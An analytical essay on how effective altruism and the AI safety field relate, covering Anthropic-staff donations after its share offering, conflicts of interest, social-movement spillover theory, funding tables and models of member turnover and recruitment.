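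A fall in AI shares would therefore hit several funders at once. If Anthropic's share price halved before anyone sold, the estimate for staff giving would drop to between $0.35 billion and $1.75 billion a year. Anthropic is a listed company with real revenue, so a repeat of FTX's fraud is unlikely, but share prices can easily halve without fraud.

AI safety advocates might even cause the fall themselves. If a law to slow AI development cut Anthropic's share price by 30%, the staff's $70 billion would shrink by $21 billion. A group that relied on their donations would make its own donors poorer if it campaigned successfully for that law. Charities can reduce their exposure to the share price by selling donated shares as soon as they receive them, but they can't do much about shares that donors have pledged and not yet given.

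### The charge of conflicted interests

Williams accuses effective altruists of being too open to handing the future to AI and too close to the companies that build it. The first complaint is about values, and it would apply even if no effective altruist had ever worked at Anthropic. The public offering makes the second complaint, which is about incentives, much stronger.

Critics sometimes describe the incentives as circular. Effective altruism made AI safety a priority, so some of its members joined AI companies. They became rich there and now donate to AI safety organizations, including some that evaluate or criticize those same companies. Even without any corruption, a small organization that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's staff in 2028 already has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

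Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a broader charge, that effective altruists' circle of concern "increasingly ends at other effective altruists". For the movement as a whole, this is hard to reconcile with Moore's estimate that about half the money goes to global health. Moore also puts Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget for careers and effective-giving groups at around $30 million, three times the previous level but under 3% of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. The charge is stronger for AI safety, where grants mostly pay researchers and trainers, many of whom came through the movement.

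Defenders of close ties reply that safety work needs access to the most advanced models. Outsiders can study downloadable models, but they need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models or see how it uses its agents internally. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in in detail because OpenAI gave it access. This is a strong argument for some people to work with companies, but not for the whole movement to do so, and the OpenAI dismissals are a reminder that a company can restrict its staff's contact with outsiders. A legal right of access, such as the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, would let evaluators do this work without depending on a company's goodwill.

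The other reply is that donors can fund their employer's critics. Thousands of employees with different views could be a more varied source of money than one couple. An employee who has sold all their shares also gains nothing financially by protecting the company. But donors often follow advisers, and there are few advisers. Moore found only nine public-facing evaluators and grantmakers with at least three full-time staff, and says that Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused charity evaluator that covers AI risk. If thousands of donors consult the same few experts, their money may go to much the same places.

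So far there is little sign that outside criticism has softened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with taking bold stands but calls its safety culture inadequate. Mowshowitz also argues that a leaked bill the company had drafted wasn't clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. But a blogger can be blunter than an organization that needs grants, and most of the new money hasn't been paid out yet.

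Researchers could test whether money from Anthropic's staff softens AI safety groups' criticism of the company. They could have people rate the groups' public statements about Anthropic without knowing who funds each group. If groups that take this money went from 40 critical statements a year to 20, while similar groups without it went from 40 to 36, the funded groups' annual count would have fallen by 16 more than the others'. Researchers should also check which groups donors pick. If staff only give to groups that were already friendly, those groups will grow relative to harsh critics even though nobody has changed their views.

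### More money, perhaps for fewer purposes

AI safety will most likely have considerably more money in 2028 than in 2026, unless AI shares crash or donors hold on to their wealth. The increase should favor work that AI companies and their staff find useful, such as technical research, evaluations and moderate regulation. Groups that want to ban superintelligence or shut down the leading companies will probably have to raise more of their money elsewhere. AI safety could then grow quickly while its best-funded organizations support a narrower range of policies.

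Effective altruism's share of this money will also become harder to determine. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes Anthropic's newly rich staff as open effective altruists, hidden ones, or people merely curious about the movement. If an employee who has never identified as an effective altruist gives $10 million to a lab that Coefficient Giving helped start, the movement shaped the lab but may not have influenced the donor.

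Donations by Anthropic staff in late 2027 and 2028 will provide the first good test of whether the money has narrowed the field. Substantial gifts to groups that oppose Anthropic's policy proposals, or that want it to stop training more powerful models, would suggest independence. If such groups received almost nothing, the reason might simply be that the donors disagree with them, so researchers would need to check what the same people supported before they owned shares.

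## AI safety as a movement of its own

Many of the people who now work on AI safety, or may soon pay for it, have never called themselves effective altruists. The field has its own training programs, events and campaigners, so it could carry on as a separate movement. Sociologists call a movement that grows out of an earlier one a "spin-off", and the passing of ideas, people, tactics or organizations between movements "spillover". Their studies give some idea of what happens afterward to both the old movement and the new one.

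### From feminism to the peace movement

Meyer and Whittier introduced the idea in *Social Movement Spillover* (1994), a case study of how the American women's movement affected the peace movement of the 1980s. They found that feminism changed how peace activists described the problem, which tactics they used, who led them and how they organized. In November 1980, for example, women surrounded the Pentagon, wove yarn across its entrances and argued that war and violence against women had the same roots.

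These influences traveled through four channels, which Ring-Ramirez and Earl (2021), in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*, list in a review of later research:

- coalitions: groups from both movements campaign together
- overlapping communities: activists from both mix socially and share a culture
- shared personnel: people who learned their politics in one movement work in the other
- changed political conditions: what one movement wins or loses alters the other's chances

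Case studies can show how one movement influences another, but not how often this happens. Ring-Ramirez and Earl point out that nearly all research on such spillover starts with movements the researcher already expects to be connected, so spillover may be rarer than the literature suggests.

In 1995, the sociologist Doug McAdam distinguished "initiator" movements from spin-offs. An initiator sets off a wave of protest, as the American civil rights movement and Poland's Solidarity did. Spin-offs are far more common and "draw their impetus and inspiration" from an initiator, according to the passage quoted in *Spin-off movements*.

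Effective altruism doesn't fit the first category well, since it set off no wave of protest. AI safety is also the older movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and that institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were studying the dangers of advanced AI before effective altruism had a name. Ring-Ramirez and Earl call it "agenda spillover" when one movement seriously takes up another's goals, as effective altruists did when they adopted AI risk. They then gave the field more money and recruits than it had ever had. So AI safety is a spin-off only in the loose sense that effective altruism turned a tiny field into a large one.

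### What happens to the parent

A spin-off could harm its parent by competing for the same members and donors. *The sequencing of social movements* (Minkoff, 1997) tested this with yearly data on the American civil rights and women's movements from 1955 to 1985. There tended to be less Black protest in years with more feminist protest (a correlation of −0.60), but the link disappeared once Minkoff controlled for political conditions and the number of Black organizations. Feminist activity also had no significant effect on how many new civil rights organizations people founded. With only 31 years of data, the study could have missed a modest effect.

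Minkoff also found that civil rights organizations contributed more to the growth of the women's movement than civil rights protests did. Their survival showed funders and officials that such groups could last, and they left behind people and resources that others could use. Protest spread from one movement to the other only when the political climate was favorable. This suggests that effective altruism's organizations have mattered more to AI safety than its publicity has.

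The American global justice movement did worse. After disrupting a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle in 1999, it stagnated while the movement in Europe flourished. Hadden and Tarrow (2008), in *Spillover or Spillout?*, attribute the stagnation to harsher policing, politicians' attempts to link protest with terrorism after September 11, and "spillout", their term for activists leaving to oppose the Iraq War. But the movement's ideas, people and tactics passed into the climate justice movement between 2007 and 2009, as Hadden (2014) traces in *Explaining Variation in Transnational Climate Change Activism*.

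The global justice case is probably the better guide to effective altruism, because effective altruism and AI safety often try to recruit the same students, much as the global justice and antiwar movements competed for the same activists. Civil rights and feminist groups recruited largely from different populations, so one could grow without depleting the other's membership.

### What AI safety took from effective altruism

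Money is the strongest link between effective altruism and AI safety, though it isn't one of Meyer and Whittier's channels. One team at Coefficient Giving has funded the training programs MATS and BlueDot Impact, as well as 80,000 Hours, CEA and university groups, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the team. The team therefore supports both effective altruism's central organization and the programs that could one day replace it as a source of recruits.

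AI safety and effective altruism also share people. Caleb Parikh, who has run EA Funds, listed well-known people in AI safety who have posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and seemed at least "EA-adjacent". They include Beth Barnes of METR, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Posting on the forum is weak evidence of membership in the movement, but there are few other fields for which one could make such a list. The two communities also share offices, conferences and the website LessWrong.

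Effective altruists look for important work that almost nobody is doing, and this habit has also influenced research. MacAskill credits it for early work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm even if they try to. In politics, the connection to effective altruism has mostly hurt AI safety groups, because critics use effective altruism's reputation against them. That gives the groups a reason to distance themselves from it.

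### A deliberate separation

Some of the movement's leaders wanted this distance before FTX collapsed. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, recommended that people recruiting for work on existential risk talk more about the risks themselves and less about effective altruism and longtermism.

By 2024 this was close to a consensus. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, people invited to an annual meeting of the movement's leaders strongly agreed that AI safety should include many people who aren't effective altruists. They also thought top universities should have separate groups for AI safety and effective altruism, and most outreach about AI should leave out effective altruist ideas. They were roughly split on whether to promote AI safety more than the movement's other ideas, so many of them supported the separation without wanting to give AI safety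 priority.

The clearest organizational change came in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and wanted to influence how AGI was developed before laws and norms were settled. It planned to keep its old articles online and still list some jobs in other fields, but to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would also do less to build the effective altruism community.

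80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed. It had long ranked AI first, and it described the new focus as applying effective altruist principles to new evidence. That defense is fair, but the change still removed an entry point. Someone who came for advice on a career in global health might have stayed to read about AI, or the other way around. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described newcomer thought the decision might be justified but objected that the community had so little say in it.

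Other organizations have made similar shifts. The Forethought Foundation used to fund doctoral students in many fields to study how to do the most good. Its successor, Forethought, studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. On many campuses, AI safety groups are displacing effective altruism groups. Some local groups have kept their causes but adopted neutral names.

### PauseAI

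The training programs mostly prepare people for professional jobs. PauseAI has separated from effective altruism in its tactics as well. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023 to campaign for an international pause on developing the most powerful AI systems. Its volunteers lobby politicians and protest outside AI companies' offices. A smaller group, Stop AI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

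Unlike a research fellowship, which has to reject most applicants, a protest group such as PauseAI wants as many people as it can get. It can recruit parents, artists and workers who have no interest in machine learning or moral philosophy. It therefore resembles the movements described by the four-stage model much more than Coefficient Giving's grantees do, and is probably more exposed to a loss of public interest. PauseAI still has some connection to effective altruism. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, previously worked at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organization.

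PauseAI and a safety team inside an AI company both want to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether the company should build its next model. Without effective altruism's shared forums and conferences, they would have fewer places to argue about it, and AI safety might split into two movements.

### Reardon's warning

In May 2025 Matt Reardon, who has worked as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, warned in *The soul of EA is in trouble* that people were keeping AI safety and dropping effective altruism. Reardon accepts that groups often need a neutral name to build alliances, but worries that people who stop discussing why AI safety matters will gradually forget the reason.

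The essay illustrates this with a retreat held by a renamed effective altruism group. Only three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian, whereas Reardon would once have expected 17 or 18 (around 70%). They reacted to a talk about earning to give as strangers might. Reardon says the story is partly fictional, so it isn't data. More seriously, Reardon reports meeting people who had completed BlueDot's course without apparently learning that anyone worried about extinction. Such people could do useful work on privacy or discrimination, but that isn't why most effective altruists funded the field.

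A reader distinguished three ways in which a group seeking influence could forget what the influence was for:

- It keeps gathering influence for a future crisis and never judges that the time has come to use it.
- Its values change in small steps. It hires well-connected outsiders, the staff most worried about extinction leave, and those who remain find the next compromise easier.
- Its members go on seeking status. Among effective altruists, people gained status by working on extinction risk, but in Washington or at an AI company they gain it by doing something else.

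The reader guessed that the third was the most common. All three are plausible, but nobody has measured how often each occurs in AI safety groups. The second resembles what happened to the Tennessee Valley Authority. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, agreed there were worrying signs but had also seen people in AI safety question whether the usual approaches were best for the world.

In a 2026 follow-up, Reardon argues that the movement was already becoming more professional and concentrating on AI before FTX collapsed. Reardon considers presenting AI safety as an ordinary profession a worthwhile experiment, but says the scandal made it "the only lifeboat in a storm". Zabel's advice from June 2022 supports this timeline. Reardon is now trying to rebuild effective altruism's in-person communities.

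One reply shows why that may be difficult. A member who doesn't work on AI wrote that conferences had become less useful because most attendees couldn't help with other causes and some looked down on them. If such members leave, the community will focus even more on AI and have fewer people able to notice if that focus is a mistake.

### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025 MacAskill said he kept meeting people who saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that had done its job by discovering AI risk and could now fade away. Others he met wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He rejected both views and proposed that the movement keep its existing causes and also take on making the transition to a world with AGI go well.

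This would mean working on problems that AI safety groups mostly neglect, such as people using AI to seize power, whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and who will govern space. MacAskill suggested that at least 30% of the movement's teaching material should cover these topics, and that about 15% of its members should work on them, later rising to 30% or more.

The main argument for working on these newer problems is that they are neglected. Technical AI safety now has fellowships and very well-paid jobs, while there is almost no route into the newer problems. MacAskill also thinks they suit effective altruists, because people who change their minds quickly do well at them. Timing gives students another reason to choose them. A 20-year-old who joined a group in 2025 might need three years before contributing much to technical safety. That could be too late if AGI arrives soon,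 but problems that last beyond its arrival would still need people to work on them.

MacAskill also thinks the movement should spend less effort on growth and more on its culture. A simple model explains why:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here V is the good the movement does, K is its money, L is its labor, A is how well it uses them, and α sets the relative importance of money. If V is 100, a 10% improvement in A adds 10. If money and labor both double, V rises to 200 and the same improvement adds 20. So spending well matters more as more money arrives from AI fortunes. But nobody can measure A, so a leader could claim for years to be improving the culture without anyone being able to check.

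### The main objections

One reader replied that a movement doesn't need a constant supply of new ideas to do good. GiveWell had just raised a record $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and charities founded by effective altruists were growing. MacAskill answered that work on the best causes may do far more good than work on merely good ones, so a slightly wrong choice can lose most of the good the movement could do.

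A researcher who already works on some of the proposed problems raised another objection. He feared that an influx of effective altruists would narrow the discussion, because they tend to judge actions by their consequences for individuals, while some of the dangers concern cultures and institutions. He wouldn't want to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers thought alike.

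Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, doubted that anyone could solve these problems without pausing AI for decades. Building careers around them might even make a pause harder to get, since people whose jobs depend on having solutions will be slow to admit they have none. MacAskill favors slowing AI down around human level but thinks short delays achieve the most. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, stretching a period of very rapid AI progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, because both double the time.

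Wei Dai replied that the benefit of a longer pause may look very different if several problems all need solving. Suppose the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The second decade adds half as much as the first. But if there are four such problems, all independent, the chance of solving all of them is 0.5⁴, or 6%, with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first (27 points against 25). A six-month delay would be much easier to get than a twenty-year one, whether MacAskill or Wei Dai is right about the benefits.

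### How much money still comes through effective altruism

The table gives rough totals for the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. Several of the 2026 figures are estimates. Longview's, for example, assumes the second half of the year will match the first. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is the sum of the public grants from two of its funds, and is higher than the $351 million it reports.

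| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Strong |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Strong |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Strong, through its founders |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million | Looser |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | None |
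| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million | Mixed |
| Total | $554 million | $1.78 billion | |

The three funders with strong ties supplied $490 million in 2025, or about 88% of the total, and should supply about 81% in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72% to 56%. These percentages could be off by several points, because some money passes from one funder to another and the OpenAI Foundation's category includes work that others wouldn't call AI safety.

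These shares cover only philanthropy. Governments and AI companies also pay for safety work, but companies don't publish comparable figures. If governments and companies together spent $500 million in 2025, effective altruism provided $490 million of the whole field's $1,054 million, or 46%. If they spent $1.5 billion, its share was 24%. Independent AI safety organizations therefore depend heavily on effective altruist money, much more than the field as a whole does.

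### Where new people come from

Effective altruism's share of newcomers is harder to estimate because it can be counted in several ways. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organizations most often recommended BlueDot's courses as preparation for a job, then the Talos Fellowship in AI policy, and then MATS. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot and MATS, so it seems likely that more than half of new staff at independent organizations pass through a program that effective altruist money supports. The share who first heard of AI safety from effective altruists is probably smaller, and falling now that AI risk is in the news. The share who would call themselves effective altruists is probably smaller still.

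The number of recruits the field would lose therefore depends on how effective altruism declines. Suppose that of every 100 newcomers, 60 took a course or fellowship paid for by effective altruists, and 30 of those 60 first heard about AI safety from the effective altruism community. If the community disappeared but its donors kept paying for training, the field would lose at most 30 people, or 15 if half of them would have found AI safety anyway. If the donors left and other funders replaced only a third of the training places, the field could lose 40.

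Coefficient Giving's staff say that surveys and interviews with people in AI safety show large effects from the organization's past spending on recruitment and training, but the staff have an obvious interest in that conclusion. A good check would be to compare universities that lost their effective altruism group but kept an AI safety group with universities that kept both, by counting how many students from each were working in AI safety five years later.

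### What AI safety would lose

The number of recruits lost may understate the damage, because some recruits are much harder to replace than others. MacAskill argues that effective altruists have been far more valuable to AI safety than other technical researchers because they look for what everyone else is missing and accept personal sacrifices. The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and was prepared to give up equity worth most of his family's wealth to be free to criticize the company. But MacAskill is not neutral, and examples of admirable people don't show how effective altruists compare with other researchers. If he is right, a field that lost only 15% of its recruits could lose a much larger share of the people who start organizations or speak out.

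The field would also lose a place where people ask whether AI safety is still the best use of their money and time. Someone who has spent ten years in AI safety has good reasons to avoid that question, but effective altruists who work on malaria or animal welfare do not, and they compete with AI safety for some of the same donors.

Recruits now matter more than they did when money was scarce. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* pointed out that as funding grows, the shortage shifts from money to good people and projects. Large new donations can't quickly make up for a collapsed recruiting network. Student groups are especially fragile. 80,000 Hours notes in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that they can greatly increase the number of students entering the field but easily collapse without strong organizers.

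Any such loss would also take time to appear. If students need about three years to become useful, a group's closure in 2026 would not reduce the supply of experienced recruits until about 2029. Until then, grants and hiring could keep growing, and the field could look independent of the movement that had supplied its staff.

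## Turnover and new generations

Every year some people leave a movement and others join, even when its size stays the same, and the newcomers may have different priorities from the people they replace. Effective altruism could therefore become more or less committed to AI safety even if no member changes their mind.

### Feminist cohorts in Columbus

Sociologists use the word "cohort" for people who joined a movement in the same period and share the outlook of that time. Whittier (1997), in *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements*, used cohorts to explain how a movement can last for decades and still change its character. The article makes three claims:

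1. Each cohort of activists keeps much the same shared identity over time, which gives the movement continuity.
2. Cohorts differ from each other, because the outside world and the movement itself were different when they joined.
3. The movement changes as newer cohorts replace older ones.

Whittier illustrated these claims with the women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, from 1969 to 1992. Whittier's 1995 book on the same case draws on organizations' documents and interviews with veterans and younger feminists. Women who had joined in the years of direct action kept their idea of feminism through the backlash of the 1980s. Those who joined during the backlash defined it differently, and the generations sometimes cooperated and sometimes clashed.

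Evidence from one movement in one city isn't enough to test a theory. The interviews may also overstate how long identities last, since women who had given up on feminism were probably harder to find. But national data show a similar pattern. *Who Are Feminists and What Do They Believe?* (Schnittker, Freese and Powell, 2003) analyzed a 1996 survey of American adults. Those born between 1936 and 1955, who were young during feminism's second wave, were more likely to call themselves feminists than younger people were. Most other social characteristics made little or no difference.

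People who join at the same age can build very different movements. Milkman (2017) compared four American movements led by Millennials, including Black Lives Matter and the campus campaign against sexual assault. All four reflected their generation's experience, but their activists came from different social groups and organized in different ways. So even if we know that effective altruism's next members will be in their twenties, we can predict little about what they will want.

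### A model of turnover

The effect of turnover on a movement's size follows from a simple equation:

next year's members = this year's members × (1 − dropout rate) + recruits

The size is stable when recruits exactly replace the people who leave, which gives:

stable size = recruits ÷ dropout rate

A movement that gains 150 recruits a year and loses 15% of its members a year settles at 1,000 members. Half of any cohort leaves within about 4.3 years (ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.85)). If recruitment fell to 75 a year, the stable size would drop to 500, but the movement would still have about 750 members after 4.3 years. A sharp fall in recruitment can therefore look like a mild decline in membership for several years.

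The same arithmetic shows how fast newcomers can change a movement's priorities. Suppose that 30% of the 1,000 members put AI first, that 60% of each year's 150 recruits do, and that nobody changes their mind. After t years the share who put AI first is 60% − 30% × 0.85^t, which is 47% after five years and 54% after ten. Recruitment changes a movement more slowly when it keeps more of its members. If only 5% of members left each year and 50 joined, the share would be 37% after five years.

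### How many effective altruists leave

The broadest estimate of effective altruism's dropout rate comes from the EA Survey, which anyone in the movement can fill in. *EA Survey 2018 Series: How Long Do EAs Stay in EA?* (Hurford and Moss, 2019) compared the number of people who took an early survey with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by that date. About 1,500 people took the 2014 survey, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, a loss of 41% in four years. Some of the missing people may have stopped taking the survey but stayed in the movement. The 885 could also include people who had joined by 2014 but skipped that year's survey, which would hide some departures.

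Hurford and Moss also matched respondents by email address and found only 27% of the 2017 respondents again a year later. That figure greatly understates retention, because many people change addresses or don't give one.

Todd's 2020 review, *More empirical data on value drift*, collected six samples and found that dropout depends heavily on how involved people are. Of 69 people at a 2014 retreat run by CEA, about 10 had dropped out six years later, including only one of the 24 speakers. One member's count of 38 acquaintances showed much higher dropout. After five years, 9 of the 16 who had been giving about half their income still did, as did 8 of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth.

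CEA (2021) checked 129 people who had said they worked for effective altruist organizations when they signed up for a 2020 conference. About six seemed to have really left. The table converts these results to yearly rates, assuming a constant risk of leaving.

| Group | Loss | Yearly rate | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey respondents, 2014–18 | 41% in 4 years | 12% | 5 years |
| People at the 2014 retreat | 14% in 6 years | 2.6% | 27 years |
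| Staff of effective altruist organizations, 2020–21 | 4.7% in 1 year | 4.7% | 14 years |

The retreat and staff samples are small, and colleagues decided who still counted as involved. Todd's team counted people as involved if they did at least as much as someone keeping a 10% pledge, so a person who gave up a planned career in the movement but kept donating at that level would not count as a dropout. Allowing for such problems, Todd guessed that over five years the movement would lose about 10% of its most committed and best-connected members, 20% of its 2,000 most engaged, and 40% of pledgers with no other involvement.

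Later data on pledgers are worse than that guess. Giving What We Can found that only about 30% of people who take its 10% pledge are recording donations on its platform five years later. Pledgers don't have to record their donations, and several say they give without doing so. But the organization surveyed some who had stopped recording and found no clear sign that most were still giving. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* concludes that attrition is faster than it had estimated, although pledgers who stay give more over time.

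About 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year. A fall from 59% to 30% over the next four years is a loss of about 16% a year, close to the 15% in the model. With 1,100 new pledges a year, about 650 people would start recording donations each year. If 16% of donors stopped each year, the number recording donations would level off at 650 ÷ 0.16, or roughly 4,100, even as the total number of pledges kept rising.

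Assuming a constant dropout rate overstates how many people will leave after they have already stayed for years. Todd expected members to leave at a lower rate in their second five years than in their first, and estimated that someone in the most engaged core has about a 70% chance of staying for a whole career.

### Dropout after FTX

Todd's estimates assumed that effective altruism would continue in roughly its current form, and Todd warned that they might be too low because the movement hadn't yet been through a major scandal. It went through one two years later, but we have no equally good estimate of how many people left afterward. In a Rethink Priorities survey from the winter of 2023–24, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year. This figure doesn't measure how many people left, because people can become less engaged without leaving, and those who had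 left completely were unlikely to answer.

Surveys of intentions have the same problem. In *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023), 84% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years. That figure is plausible for people who had already chosen to stay, since it is slightly below Todd's guess for the most engaged members and above the retention in the survey's data from 2014 to 2018.

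Even a large rise in departures would be easy to miss. CEA calculated that it would need a sample of 185 people to reliably detect a rise in the yearly dropout rate from 5% to 10%, and its study of staff included only 129.

It's also hard to say whether effective altruism keeps its members better than other movements do. West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, spent a day looking for comparisons and concluded that its retention was probably slightly above average. The comparisons are very rough. In a study of Southern Baptist megachurches, 8% or 42% of the most involved teenagers dropped out, depending on whether moderate involvement counted as staying. West's best historical case was Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights project in Mississippi. Twenty years later, 48% of its volunteers were active in a social movement, compared with 33% of applicants who had withdrawn. That fits Whittier's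 claim that early activism leaves a lasting mark, though the volunteers may have been more committed to begin with.

### Effective altruism's cohorts

Effective altruism's earliest members joined a movement that was, at least in public, mostly about giving to the poor. Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in the 2015 EA Survey. People who joined during the boom of 2020–22 found a very different movement, in which, as Reardon remembers it, anyone with a plausible idea could get funding, move to the San Francisco Bay Area and start work. The next cohort joined after FTX collapsed, when the movement's name had become an embarrassment and growth was slower. Giving What We Can gained about 600 pledgers in 2023 and about 900 in 2024.

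People who joined after FTX collapsed were about 28 on average when they first got involved, compared with about 25 for the earliest members. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of survey respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. The average age of respondents rose from 27.4 in 2014 to 32.4 in 2024. If no one had joined or left, it would have risen by ten years, so turnover offset about half of the aging.

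In the 2024 survey, people who joined during the boom rated their chances of staying about the same as everyone else did. One might expect them to leave fastest, because many of them came when money and jobs were plentiful. The survey only covered people who hadn't already left.

Whittier's theory suggests that early members should still favor global health and later ones AI, but the survey evidence for this is weak. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization*, analyzed about 1,850 responses. AI risk and global health tied for first place, with 35% of respondents calling AI a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health. Of the traits the researchers tested, including age, year of joining and student status, engagement best predicted people's preferences. Highly engaged respondents wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to causes concerned with the long-term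 future, compared with 30% among the less engaged. Once the researchers accounted for engagement, the year someone joined made no substantial difference to how they would divide resources.

This may be because people come to care more about AI as they get more involved, or because people who don't care about AI never get very involved. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series: Cause Prioritization* supports the first explanation. It found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining, and that 54% of the switchers, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved to reducing catastrophic risks or improving the long-term future. But the survey missed people who disliked the movement's growing interest in AI and left, so it can't show how much of the change came from departures.

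Effective altruism has therefore changed through conversion as well as replacement. I don't think this contradicts Whittier's first claim, because that claim is about identity.

Effective altruists share a way of choosing causes, so someone who moved from malaria work to AI safety may still have the identity they joined with.

### Students and trainees

University groups are recovering from a low base. Li and colleagues published counts for introductory fellowships (discussion courses run by student groups) and for CEA's online courses.

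| Graduates | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships at CEA's pilot universities | 113 | 235 |
| Fellowships at other groups CEA supports | about 650 | about 700 |
| Online courses | 561 | 769 |
| Total | about 1,320 | about 1,700 |

The total rose by about 29%, and more than half of the increase came from the online courses. Attendance at introductory events at the pilot universities tripled, from 205 to 638. CEA was supporting more groups in 2025, so these figures don't show that the typical group grew.

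AI safety's own training programs take fewer people but bring them much closer to a job. If MATS takes 300 fellows a year and 80% go on to work in the field, as past alumni have, it alone supplies about 240 people a year. About one in seven of CEA's 1,700 graduates would have to end up in AI safety to match that.

Student organizers also have a harder audience than they did in 2015. One reader of Reardon's essay observed that half of the people who might join now think AI is clearly the biggest issue, while the other half think it is overhyped, so it is hard to design a course for both. Reardon replied that effective altruism should be where people go to work out which view is right. Another reader wondered whether the movement had suited a social context that no longer exists. Whittier's second claim partly supports that worry, since a student who joins in 2026 can't have the experience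 that formed the founders.

### Who will do AI safety work in 2030

New entrants will probably change effective altruism's community faster than its AI commitment. If pledgers keep dropping out at 16% a year, about half of those active in 2026 will still be active in 2030. If the 2,000 most engaged members leave at the rate Todd guessed, about 84% of them will remain in 2030. Most of the people who do the movement's AI safety work are among these engaged members, so a few years of poor recruitment would do little damage to that work before 2030.

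Newcomers who become more involved should also strengthen the movement's commitment to AI safety, because highly engaged members favor it regardless of when they joined. That pattern comes from years when effective altruism was one of the few ways into AI safety, and it might not last. Students who care only about AI safety can now enter the field without joining the movement, so those who still join may increasingly have other interests.

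Effective altruism's share of the AI safety workforce is likely to fall even if the movement keeps supplying more people. Suppose the field has 2,000 workers, 60% of whom came through effective altruism. It loses 10% of its workers each year but recruits enough to still grow by 25% a year, and a quarter of the recruits come through the movement. After four years, the number of workers who came through effective altruism would rise from 1,200 to about 1,680, but their share would fall from 60% to 34%.

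People who come directly to AI safety may be more loyal to it than those who come through effective altruism. Reardon says that if the prospect of transformative AI disappeared, the best effective altruists would start reading about animal welfare the next day. If cohorts keep the identity they joined with, people who entered the field as AI safety professionals would be slower to leave, even when the evidence suggested they should.
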